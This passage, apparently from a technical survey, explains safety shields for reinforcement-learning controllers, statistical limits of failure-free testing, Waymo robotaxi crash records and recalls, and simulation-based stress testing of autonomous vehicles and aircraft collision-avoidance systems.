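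An absolute threshold does bound the total risk. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* proves that if each permitted action has a risk of at most r, and the shield always permits at least one action, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. In the four-state example, this bound is 0.34, which equals the true risk. For the vehicle, the bound is useless. The limit r must be at least 0.0001, or the shield would block braking as well as swerving. The bound for a million steps is then practically 1, while the true risk of always braking is 0.095. The bound is this loose because it applies r to every step, although only about one step in 1,000 is a conflict.

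Threshold shields can still prevent many failures. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns to cross a slippery grid containing lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 made the agent keep its distance from the lava, with few violations during training. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

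### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

A shield that remembers the whole run can do better than one that checks each action separately. In the four-state example, it could permit B once and then block it. Heck and colleagues ask how far this can go. Given a limit ν on the total risk, they want a shield with two properties:

- It is safe, meaning that it keeps the total risk at or below ν for every controller.
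- It is maximally permissive, so it never alters a policy whose total risk is already at or below ν.

The classical shield has both properties when ν = 0. Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP for which no shield has both.

The example for ν = 0.5 has five states. From the start, the system goes left or right with probability 0.5 each. On either side, the controller can take a harmless action or a risky one that always leads to a bad state.

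| Policy | Total risk | Within the limit of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| harmless action on both sides | 0 | yes |
| risky action on the left only | 0.5 | yes |
| risky action on the right only | 0.5 | yes |
| risky action on both sides | 1 | no |

Suppose the system has gone left and the controller proposes the risky action. If the shield blocks it, it alters the policy that takes risks only on the left, which is within the limit. If the shield permits it, it must block the risky action on the right, because otherwise it would allow the policy that takes risks on both sides, which exceeds the limit. But blocking the risky action on the right alters the policy that takes risks only there, which is also within the limit.

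Whether the risky action is acceptable on the left depends on what the controller would have done on the right. Each run visits only one side, so the shield cannot observe this, even with a better algorithm or a longer memory.

The theorem assumes that the shield knows only the run so far and the controller's present choice. An engineer who could analyse the entire policy could calculate its total risk and accept or reject it as a whole. But shields are mainly used for policies that are too large to analyse or are still learning, where this approach is little help.

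### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that each give up part of one property. An optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible on every path the run did not take. Along the actual run, it adds up the extra risk of the controller's choices:

incurred risk = Σ_k P(run up to step k) × (lowest achievable risk after the choice at step k − lowest achievable risk before it).

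It permits a choice as long as this sum is at most ν minus the lowest achievable risk from the start. After that, it permits only the safest actions. An optimistic shield is maximally permissive, but its safety guarantee is weak. For any single run, it ensures only that some safe policy could have taken the same actions.

A pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for the paths not taken. It adds up how much safer the controller's choices were than the most dangerous ones available, and permits risky choices only once this sum reaches the highest possible risk minus ν. This keeps the total risk within ν for every controller, but the shield may block a safe policy whenever an unsafe one could have made the same choices so far. In the example with two sides, the pessimistic shield blocks the risky action on both sides, while the optimistic shield permits it on both.

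The vehicle example shows how weak these guarantees can be. With a limit of 0.1 over a million steps, the optimistic shield has an allowance of 0.1 − 0.095 = 0.005. Each swerve adds at most 0.0004 to the risk, but the formula multiplies this by the probability of the exact run so far. The probability that the first conflict comes at a particular step is at most 0.001, and later conflicts get even less weight. A vehicle that always swerves therefore uses up less than 0.000001 on any run, so the optimistic shield never intervenes and the total risk is 0.39.

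The weak guarantee still holds, because a policy that swerves only when conflicts occur at exactly those steps would be safe. The pessimistic shield is instead too strict. It permits a swerve only after a run has accumulated a credit of 0.39 − 0.1 = 0.29, and no run accumulates even a millionth, so the shield makes the vehicle brake in every conflict.

A saturated shield lies between these extremes. It is safe, but permitting any additional policy would make it unsafe. In the example with two sides, a saturated shield could permit the risky action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, for any p from 0 to 1. For the vehicle, a shield that permits swerving in the first 13 conflicts is nearly saturated, since a 14th swerve would raise the risk to just over 0.1. Another shield could permit the swerves in later conflicts instead. Neither is more permissive than the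 other, so the engineer has to decide which safe policies matter most.

Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist but have no algorithm that constructs one outright. They approximate one by starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions and going through a log of the controller's past choices. They add each choice to the shield if the worst-case total risk stays within ν. The order matters because adding an unimportant choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk to add a later one.

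The shield can also learn during operation, as long as it changes only between runs. If it changed during a run, it would permit the risky action on whichever side the system reached, and a controller that takes risks on both sides would again be certain to fail.

### How much the shields permitted in tests

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management task and two drone deliveries. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states. The results below are for a controller that pursued its reward without regard to safety, with ν = 0.2. Each cell after the no-shield column gives the probability of reaching a bad state and the share of the controller's choices that the shield permitted.

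| Problem | No shield | Safest actions only | Threshold | Built during operation | Built from a log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| corridor | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 94% | 0.125, 97% |
| power management | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% |
| smaller drone task | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| larger drone task | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

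In the corridor, the controller was within the limit without any shield, so an ideal shield would have changed nothing. The shield that permitted only the safest actions blocked 98% of the controller's choices. The threshold shield did nothing in the power-management and smaller drone tasks, and the risk stayed above the limit in both. In the larger drone task, it kept the risk below the limit and permitted more actions than either shield with a guarantee. A user of a threshold shield would have to calculate the total risk separately to know which outcome to expect.

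The threshold shield in the table limits how much an action adds to the risk. Heck and colleagues also tried limiting the risk to a multiple of the lowest achievable risk. The lowest achievable risk was zero in all four problems, so the limit was also zero and that shield blocked every risky choice. The pessimistic shield was also too conservative, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the threshold shield.

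The shields built from a log had an advantage because the log recorded a million steps of the same controller that they then supervised. They did less well when the controller's behaviour was hard to learn from. For a controller that acted at random in the smaller drone task, a shield built from its log permitted 72% of choices, the same as the shield that permitted only the safest actions.

Heck and colleagues tested runs of 50 steps with limits no lower than 0.01. A million-step run with a risk of one in ten million per step is well outside that range. They also report that building a shield during operation gets slower in proportion to the length of the run.

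### Shielding with imperfect perception

A shield that looks up the wrong state may permit the wrong action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* addresses this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a classifier's single guess into a set of guesses. A separate collection of labelled images, the calibration data, determines how large the sets have to be. The method guarantees that

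P(the true state is in the predicted set) ≥ 1 − α

for a new image from the same distribution as the calibration data. The shield then permits an action only if it would be permissible in every state in the set.

This guarantee covers one image at a time. If α = 0.05 and errors are independent, the probability that the true state is in the set at every step of a 30-step run may be as low as 0.95³⁰ = 0.21. The guarantee is also an average over all images, so rare states have little effect on it. The vehicle in the running example spends about one step in 1,000 in conflict, so a perception system could miss every conflict and still achieve 99.9% coverage.

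The researchers want to prove a local form of safety, in which, with probability at least 1 − α, some later policy can keep the risk within the limit after a permitted action, assuming perfect perception from then on. They have not yet proved this because their calibration data come from a system that acts at random without a shield, and adding a shield changes which states the system visits. They suggest recalibrating repeatedly with data from the shielded system, but leave this and any guarantee for a whole run to future work.

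The researchers simulated a wheeled robot as a stand-in for an airplane following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network sorted camera images into 15 states, one for each combination of five positions and three headings. The researchers collected 5,500 images, used 15% of them for calibration and measured the network's error rates on another 15%. They put these rates into an MDP and used PRISM to calculate three probabilities for runs of up to 30 steps: that the robot fails by leaving the taxiway or turning too far, that it gets stuck because the shield permits no action, and that it completes the run.

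The conformal shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that used only the network's single guess. But higher coverage requires larger sets of states, and a larger set is less likely to have an action that is permissible in every state. With 95% coverage, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. With 99% or 99.5% coverage, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

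An airplane stuck on a taxiway can stop and ask for help, but the vehicle in a conflict doesn't have that option because braking is itself one of the risky actions. The calculation also assumes that perception errors depend only on the true state at each step. On a real taxiway, glare that causes the network to make an error in one image may well cause another in the next, so long runs of errors could be more common than the model predicts.

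### Assumptions behind the guarantees

Every guarantee in this section requires that a safe enough option exists. The classical shield requires at least one state from which the system can avoid failure with certainty, and Heck and colleagues assume that some policy meets the limit ν. In the vehicle example, no policy can achieve a million-step risk below 0.095, so no shield can either. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirement in such cases, if possible.

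A pedestrian may move between the time a car observes their position and the time it acts. *Towards Responsible AI* therefore develops shields that permit an action only if it is safe for every position the pedestrian could have reached by then. A shield that does its calculations during operation may also not finish before the next decision, so *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* recommends this kind of shield only where the system can wait.

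Researchers disagree about whether a shield can be removed after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* suggests that it may be, once the controller has learned an optimal policy. However, in experiments with a two-player version of the computer game Snake, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues found that controllers trained with a shield usually behaved less safely once it was removed than controllers trained without one, even when they had been penalised for each blocked action. The shield improved performance during training in every case, but the controllers had not learned to avoid unsafe actions on their own.

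The most demanding assumption is that the model is correct. A classical shield needs to know only which transitions are possible, so a probability that is wrong by a factor of ten doesn't affect it. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a coarse model is good enough if it includes everything that can really happen, but a missing transition can make the shield fail.

Shields that use a risk limit also depend on the probabilities. If the true danger of braking is ten times the value in the running example's table, then for a controller that always swerves, adding a shield that always makes the vehicle brake raises the million-step risk from 0.39 to 0.63.

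## What failure-free trials and fleet records show

The proofs about controllers and shields assume that braking in a conflict ends in a serious collision with probability 0.0001. The most direct way to check that figure is to put vehicles through many conflicts and count the serious collisions. A good vehicle will usually have none, so the evidence consists mostly of failure-free trials.

### The zero-failure bound

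If every trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure.

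In the running example, the limit reaches 0.0001 after 30,000 conflicts without a serious collision. Conflicts arise in about one step in 1,000, so this takes 30 million steps. That is 35 days of driving at ten steps a second, or nearly two years at one step every two seconds.

A clean record supports only a weak claim about an equally long period afterwards. If a vehicle completes a million steps, including about 1,000 conflicts, without a serious collision, the upper limit on the probability of a serious collision is 0.003 per conflict. At that rate, the risk of at least one serious collision over the next million steps is 95%. To show that this risk is at most 0.1, the vehicle needs about 28 million steps without a serious collision.

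A good vehicle can easily fail the test. If its true probability of a serious collision is exactly 0.0001 per conflict, it gets through 30,000 conflicts without one only 5% of the time. At half that probability it passes 22% of the time, and at a tenth of it, 74%. A manufacturer can plan a test that allows some serious collisions, but allowing one raises the requirement to about 47,000 conflicts, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000. The manufacturer also has to choose the plan in advance. If it stops at 30,000 conflicts when there has been no serious collision but extends the test to 47,000 when there has been one, a vehicle at exactly 0.0001 passes with probability 7.6% instead of 5%.

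### Requirements that testing could not reach

Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. According to the summary in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017), they found that showing a rate below one fatality per 10⁹ hours takes a multiple of 10⁹ hours of testing. By the zero-failure bound, the multiple is three. Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, and a thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 342 years. The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures of large airplanes is just as low, so testing alone cannot demonstrate compliance with it.

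Kalra and Paddock did the calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. When Morton and colleagues wrote a year later, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had the longest test record, at just over four million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the true death rate could have been nearly 70 times the human one.

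Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by June 2026. A fleet can therefore reach mileage on the scale that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo did so by carrying passengers for years. Regulators had to decide whether to allow this passenger service long before the evidence existed.

*California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) describes California's April 2026 rules, which require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy light vehicles. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash establishes only that the crash rate is at most one per 17,000 miles. Morton and colleagues estimate that human drivers go 530,000 miles between police-reported crashes, so a car could pass with a crash rate 30 times as high. The mileage may expose gross faults, but it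 cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

### What a prior belief adds

The zero-failure bound uses only the trials. Bayesian methods combine them with what engineers believed beforehand, which can shorten the testing a great deal.

Morton and colleagues describe the belief with a gamma distribution. Let λ be the expected number of serious collisions in 10,000 conflicts, so that the requirement of 0.0001 per conflict becomes λ ≤ 1. The gamma distribution has two parameters, α and β, with mean α/β and variance α/β². After k serious collisions in n blocks of 10,000 conflicts, the update is simple:

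Gamma(α, β) becomes Gamma(α + k, β + n).

Testing ends once this belief gives λ ≤ 1 a probability of at least 95%.

With a very vague prior (α = 1 and β close to 0), the vehicle needs three failure-free blocks, or 30,000 conflicts, the same as the zero-failure bound. With one of the priors that Morton and colleagues use, which has mean 0.5 and variance 0.1 (α = 2.5 and β = 5), about 5,400 failure-free conflicts are enough. But this prior already gives λ ≤ 1 a probability of 92% before the first test, so the tests only raise it from 92% to 95%. If the prior is wrong and the vehicle is twice as dangerous as the requirement allows, it still has a 34% chance of passing. With 30,000 conflicts, that chance would be 0.25%.

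Morton and colleagues accept that anyone who uses the method seriously must justify the prior, and they suggest drawing on similar systems, more frequent kinds of event or simulation. Prior evidence does not always reduce the amount of testing needed. If it suggests a rate just under the limit, such as 0.9, it reduces testing only when engineers trust it a great deal. With moderate trust, it increases testing because it makes a rate above the limit a serious possibility.

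Littlewood and Wright's stricter stopping rule requires a high probability of no failures in a given number of future tests. Under the vague prior, a 95% probability of no serious collision in the next 10,000 conflicts requires 190,000 conflicts without one.

### Scheduling the tests

Real-world tests can hurt people, so a manufacturer also has to decide how many to run and when. Morton and colleagues treat this decision as an MDP of its own. The true event rate is hidden, which would normally call for a POMDP, but the gamma belief depends only on two totals: the tests so far, N, and the hazardous events in them, K. The pair (K, N) can therefore serve as the state. The action is the number of tests to run in the next quarter, and the current belief gives the probability of each possible number of new events k. The reward for a quarter is

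η − (1 − η)k if the belief reaches the required level, and −(1 − η)k if it does not.

With η = 0.95, proving the system safe counts as much as avoiding 19 hazardous events. The algorithm works backwards from the last quarter, much like the recursion for the reachability probability.

A manufacturer that looks only one quarter ahead should stop testing once its observed event rate exceeds the limit, unless it values success extremely highly. At 95% credibility, it would have to value success at least as much as avoiding 1,800 hazardous events. With several quarters left, continuing after a bad start can make sense if the record is still short or if engineers expect to improve the system. Testing should be heaviest when the observed rate is low but the record is too short to prove much.

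The weakest part of the model is its treatment of improvements. The model lets the event rate fall between quarters as engineers fix faults, but its stopping rule adds up old and new results as if the rate had never changed. Events from before a fix therefore count against the improved system, and if an update made the system worse, earlier event-free tests would still count in its favour. The model allows for harmful updates, but in Morton and colleagues' worked example every update either helps or changes nothing.

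### What robotaxi fleets have recorded

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo compares its reported crashes with human crash rates on a public data page. The page covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026.

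| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

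The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its own crash rates, and assume no uncertainty in the human benchmark.

To build that benchmark, Waymo's researchers take police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where the robotaxis drive most. They count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a fleet's crashes per mile with all human crashes per mile would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

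They also assume that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raise the human rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but Waymo points out that nobody has good figures for how many miles such drivers cover. Insurance claims provide some evidence about newer cars. Waymo describes a study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference.

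Waymo has a stake in these results, but it publishes the identifying number of every crash so that others can repeat the analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) independently examined the federal data and also found a falling crash rate per million miles. Crashes in Los Angeles had still tripled in a year because many more of the cars were on the road.

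### Which severities the miles can support

For injuries of any kind and for airbag deployments, the counts are large enough that chance cannot explain the difference from human drivers, and large enough to compare types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles are down 96% at intersections (15 against an expected 404) but only 48% in rear-end collisions (88 against an expected 169). For head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, the difference is not statistically significant (9 against an expected 13).

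The serious-injury figure is based on three crashes and has changed more than the others. A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found a reduction of 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and Waymo put it at 92% after 170 million miles. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks cases as unknown until then. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. The serious-injury rate would still be far below the benchmark, so the conclusion that Waymo's cars have fewer of these crashes is more certain than the exact percentage.

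For single cities, the evidence on serious crashes is much thinner. Waymo lists a reduction of 100% in three of them because it had no serious crash there, but the zero-failure bound gives very different limits:

| City | Miles without a serious crash (millions) | 95% upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
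| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence of a rate below the human benchmark. The Austin record is borderline, and the Atlanta record is compatible with a rate above the benchmark. In an earlier update, Waymo noted that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the miles its cars drove in Atlanta, and that its cars had none. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of no serious crashes over the same distance.

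Waymo has not driven enough miles to show that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.7 fatal crashes over Waymo's total distance. To show a lower rate, Waymo would need 300 million miles with no fatal crash, about 470 million with one or 630 million with two. The company says it has too few miles to make a claim about deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

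Waymo also counts each crash once, classed by its worst injury, so a collision that seriously injured ten people would add as much to the total as one that seriously injured one person.

### The school-bus recall

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of all 3,067 of its driverless cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. This fault does not appear in the crash figures because it caused no collisions.

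Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, but years of driving with the old prediction method had not tested the feature with the new one.

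The first known case occurred on 22 September, a few days after the release reached most of the fleet. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after an incident in Georgia. The fleet was then covering about two million miles a week, from which NHTSA reasonably inferred that there had probably been other incidents. The school district in Austin later documented 19 incidents. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a letter from the district's lawyer that describes a car passing a bus while a student was still in the road.

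Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company declined to suspend service near schools because it considered the fix sufficient. But the violations continued. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

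Both statements can be true even if the fix helped. Only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, and NHTSA's new inquiry came a year later, so most incidents would have come after the fix even if the rate had fallen by three quarters. The later incidents do show that the fix was incomplete.

At least one of them had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past (National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. The assistant is part of the interference function, and updating the car's software does not correct a human error.

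A rough calculation shows how rare such a fault can be. In January 2026, Waymo's safety chief said the fleet encountered school buses thousands of times a week (quoted in Education Week, 2026). At 2,000 encounters a week, the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault over seven weeks came to about one per 1,200 encounters. The roughly 20 school weeks without a citation since March would contain 40,000 encounters, which puts the upper limit on the citation rate at about one in 13,000. That would be a real improvement, provided that police and bus cameras catch violations as often as before and that the encounters are independent.

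### Failures that come in groups

Cars that run the same software tend to fail in the same situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for a later recall, describes Waymo cars that drove into freeway construction zones. One did so in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more cases occurred there on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones of a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area.

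That makes 13 events in 38 days. If they had been independent and equally likely on every day, the chance of seven falling on the same day would have been about three in a million. The cars evidently met the same closures and made the same mistake. Statistically, the record is closer to three independent failures than to 13, so the rate is much less certain. With 13 independent events, the upper limit of the 95% interval is 1.7 times the estimate, but with three it is 2.9 times. Likewise, if a thousand cars pass one well-marked closure without trouble, the result is closer to one independent trial than to a thousand.

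The cause can also be outside the software. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that robotaxis shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. An outage can affect every car in a district at once, no matter how reliable each car is.

Shared software makes a fault easier to establish, because one failure can show that every car has it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway. Because of this, Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless cars and restricted where and when they could drive in bad weather, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). No number of miles on dry roads could have shown that the cars didn't have the fault.

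In principle, shared software is also quick to repair. Waymo's update for the school-bus fault reached its whole fleet in 12 days. The construction-zone fault was harder to fix. Waymo installed new software in June, but eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The company added restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a coned-off area on 9 November. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway service nationwide.

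A second recall in the same month involved a collision. A Waymo car stopped at a police officer's signal, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the traffic cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The fault is an example of the memory problem in POMDPs, because the car needed to act on a signal it could no longer see.

### New software and new roads

Each software release changes the policy, so strictly speaking the count of trials starts again. The faulty school-bus release was in wide use for about eight weeks, and at two million miles a week the fleet drove some 16 million miles with it. Even if the release had made serious crashes ten times as frequent as Waymo's average, the fleet would have had a 17% chance of having none over that distance, so serious-crash data accumulate too slowly to vet a single release.

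Waymo pools all its releases because splitting the miles would leave too few in each group. The pooled rate describes the past fleet well, but it applies to the next release only if that release is about as safe as its predecessors. For judging that, the number of releases matters more than the number of miles. If ten releases in a row introduced no dangerous fault, the 95% upper limit on the chance of the next release introducing one is 26%. After 30 such releases, the limit is still about 10%. Waymo says it decides whether a release is safe enough by other means, including tests against fixed criteria, and uses the crash record to check those decisions afterwards.

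A safe record in one city is also an uncertain guide to another, because the human rate of serious crashes in San Francisco is about four times that in Phoenix. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) did not compare itself with human drivers in Atlanta and Mountain View because it had driven too few miles there. It now operates in more than ten major cities, but its comparison covers five areas. The comparison excludes freeways, although Waymo began carrying passengers on them in 2025.

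### How operators and critics read the record

Waymo emphasised its overall record when it announced the school-bus recall. In a statement published by The Robot Report, its safety chief said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The data page is consistent with that figure, listing 7 such crashes against an expected 93. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on surface streets in the cities with long records.

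Regulators have mostly objected to particular behaviour. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo answered that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. But even after 30 independent entries without harm, the upper limit on the risk per entry would still be about 10%. The good record on surface streets does not lower that limit.

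Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue from the school-bus recall in *Assured Autonomy* that average performance is a weak guide where the stakes are high, because rare conditions can account for most of the harm. The data cannot yet rule this out for Waymo's cars, most clearly for deaths. Even so, the cars appear to have avoided several hundred injury crashes.

The same crash can be read as evidence for or against a system's safety. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo presented the reduced impact speed as evidence of a safety benefit, while NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been driving more cautiously near a school at drop-off time. The conclusion depends on which driver the car is compared with. A driver who approached at the same speed might have hit the child harder, but one who had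 slowed down earlier might not have hit the child at all.

The Teamsters (2026), a union whose members include truck drivers, cite Waymo's incidents in a lawsuit against California's new rules for driverless heavy trucks. They say that every day brings new evidence of danger from robotaxis, but crash rates contradict this as a general claim. Their argument about trucks is stronger, because a truck weighs up to 16 times as much as a robotaxi and drives at freeway speed, so the robotaxis' recalls and low injury rates do not test the safety of driverless trucks. The rules require 500,000 test miles per phase. A phase without a crash would bound the crash rate at one per 167,000 miles, about three times the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers.

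## What simulation finds about rare failures

Fleet records grow slowly, and the serious collisions in them are real. In a simulator, engineers can put a vehicle through a million conflicts without hurting anyone, and replay any run to see what went wrong. They do this with three different aims:

- Finding a failure, which researchers call falsification. One run that ends in the unsafe set is enough.
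- Finding the most likely failure, meaning the single run with the highest probability among those that end in the unsafe set.
- Estimating the probability of failure, which is the sum of the probabilities of all those runs.

Falsification on its own reveals little about risk, because a thorough search can nearly always find some failure. For instance, an oncoming car can swerve into the vehicle's lane too late for any controller to avoid a crash. Some methods therefore try to keep the failures realistic. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) starts from a collision and runs the traffic backwards to find a physically feasible lead-up. *RCG* (2025) scores generated scenarios with a model trained partly on real crashes.

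The total probability of failure can also be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. In the running example, with a vehicle that always brakes, the most likely run with a serious collision goes from cruise to conflict to collision in the first two steps. Its probability is 10⁻⁷, but the risk over a million steps is 0.095, about 950,000 times as large, because the collision can come at almost any step. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that no other failure can be more probable than the most likely one, but this limits only the probability of each single run, not their sum.

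### Why plain simulation is slow

Plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, draws every disturbance with its real probability and counts the failures. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of runs N needed to estimate a probability p with relative error ε:

N ≈ (1 − p) / (p ε²).

Here ε is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p. Reducing ε to 10% requires observing about 100 failures, however rare they are. That takes about a billion runs when p = 10⁻⁷ and a hundred billion when p = 10⁻⁹.

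In the running example, 10⁻⁷ is the probability that a vehicle starting in cruise has a serious collision within two steps. Almost all of the billion runs would show a vehicle cruising. An engineer can skip these by starting every run in a conflict, where the probability of a serious collision is 0.0001. Estimating this probability to within 10% takes about a million runs, and multiplying the estimate by 0.001, the probability of a conflict, gives the two-step probability. If the 0.001 is also unknown, the engineer can estimate it to within 10% by simulating another 100,000 steps from cruise, and the combined error is then about 14%.

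The shortcut of starting runs in a conflict works because every serious collision in the model follows one. If a truck could also hit the cruising vehicle from behind, these runs would miss those collisions. In a realistic simulator, nobody has a complete list of the states that come before a failure, so the search has to find them.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely failure by building a second MDP around the first. Its states are those of the whole simulation. Its actions are the disturbances x, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next move, and the controller under test becomes part of the transition function. A reinforcement learner acts as the tester and chooses disturbances to earn this reward:

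- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in the unsafe set.
- −d if the run ends anywhere else, where d is the distance by which the system avoided failure.
- log p(x | s) for each disturbance along the way.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total. The distance d guides the search before it has found any failure, because a near miss receives a smaller penalty than a wide one.

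The bonus R_E has to be large enough for a collision to score higher than a safe run. Suppose that in a conflict the pedestrian suddenly speeds up with probability 0.01, the sensors independently lose sight of the pedestrian with probability 0.01, and braking ends in a serious collision exactly when both happen. The probability of a serious collision is then 0.0001, as in the table. The two disturbances add log 0.0001, or −9.2, to the tester's total. A run with neither disturbance has almost no such penalty, and if the vehicle stops five metres short, its total is about −5. The safe run therefore scores higher with R_E = 0, but the collision scores higher with R_E = 100.

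In Koren and colleagues' crosswalk test, the car starts 35 metres away at 11.2 m/s, and the tester controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X has since become the standard meant to replace an older system, TCAS. Because the researchers had only a compiled program whose internal state they could not read, their tester chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search could return to any earlier point by replaying them.

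A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time on a laptop, plain simulation found none. The encounters began in configurations likely to lead to a near-collision, and the tester then chose the pilots' manoeuvres, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

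Some of the failures exposed a real weakness in encounters between three aircraft. The systems coordinate in pairs, and all three aircraft could receive conflicting messages and follow identical climb rates as they closed in on each other. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find faults that matter outside the simulator.

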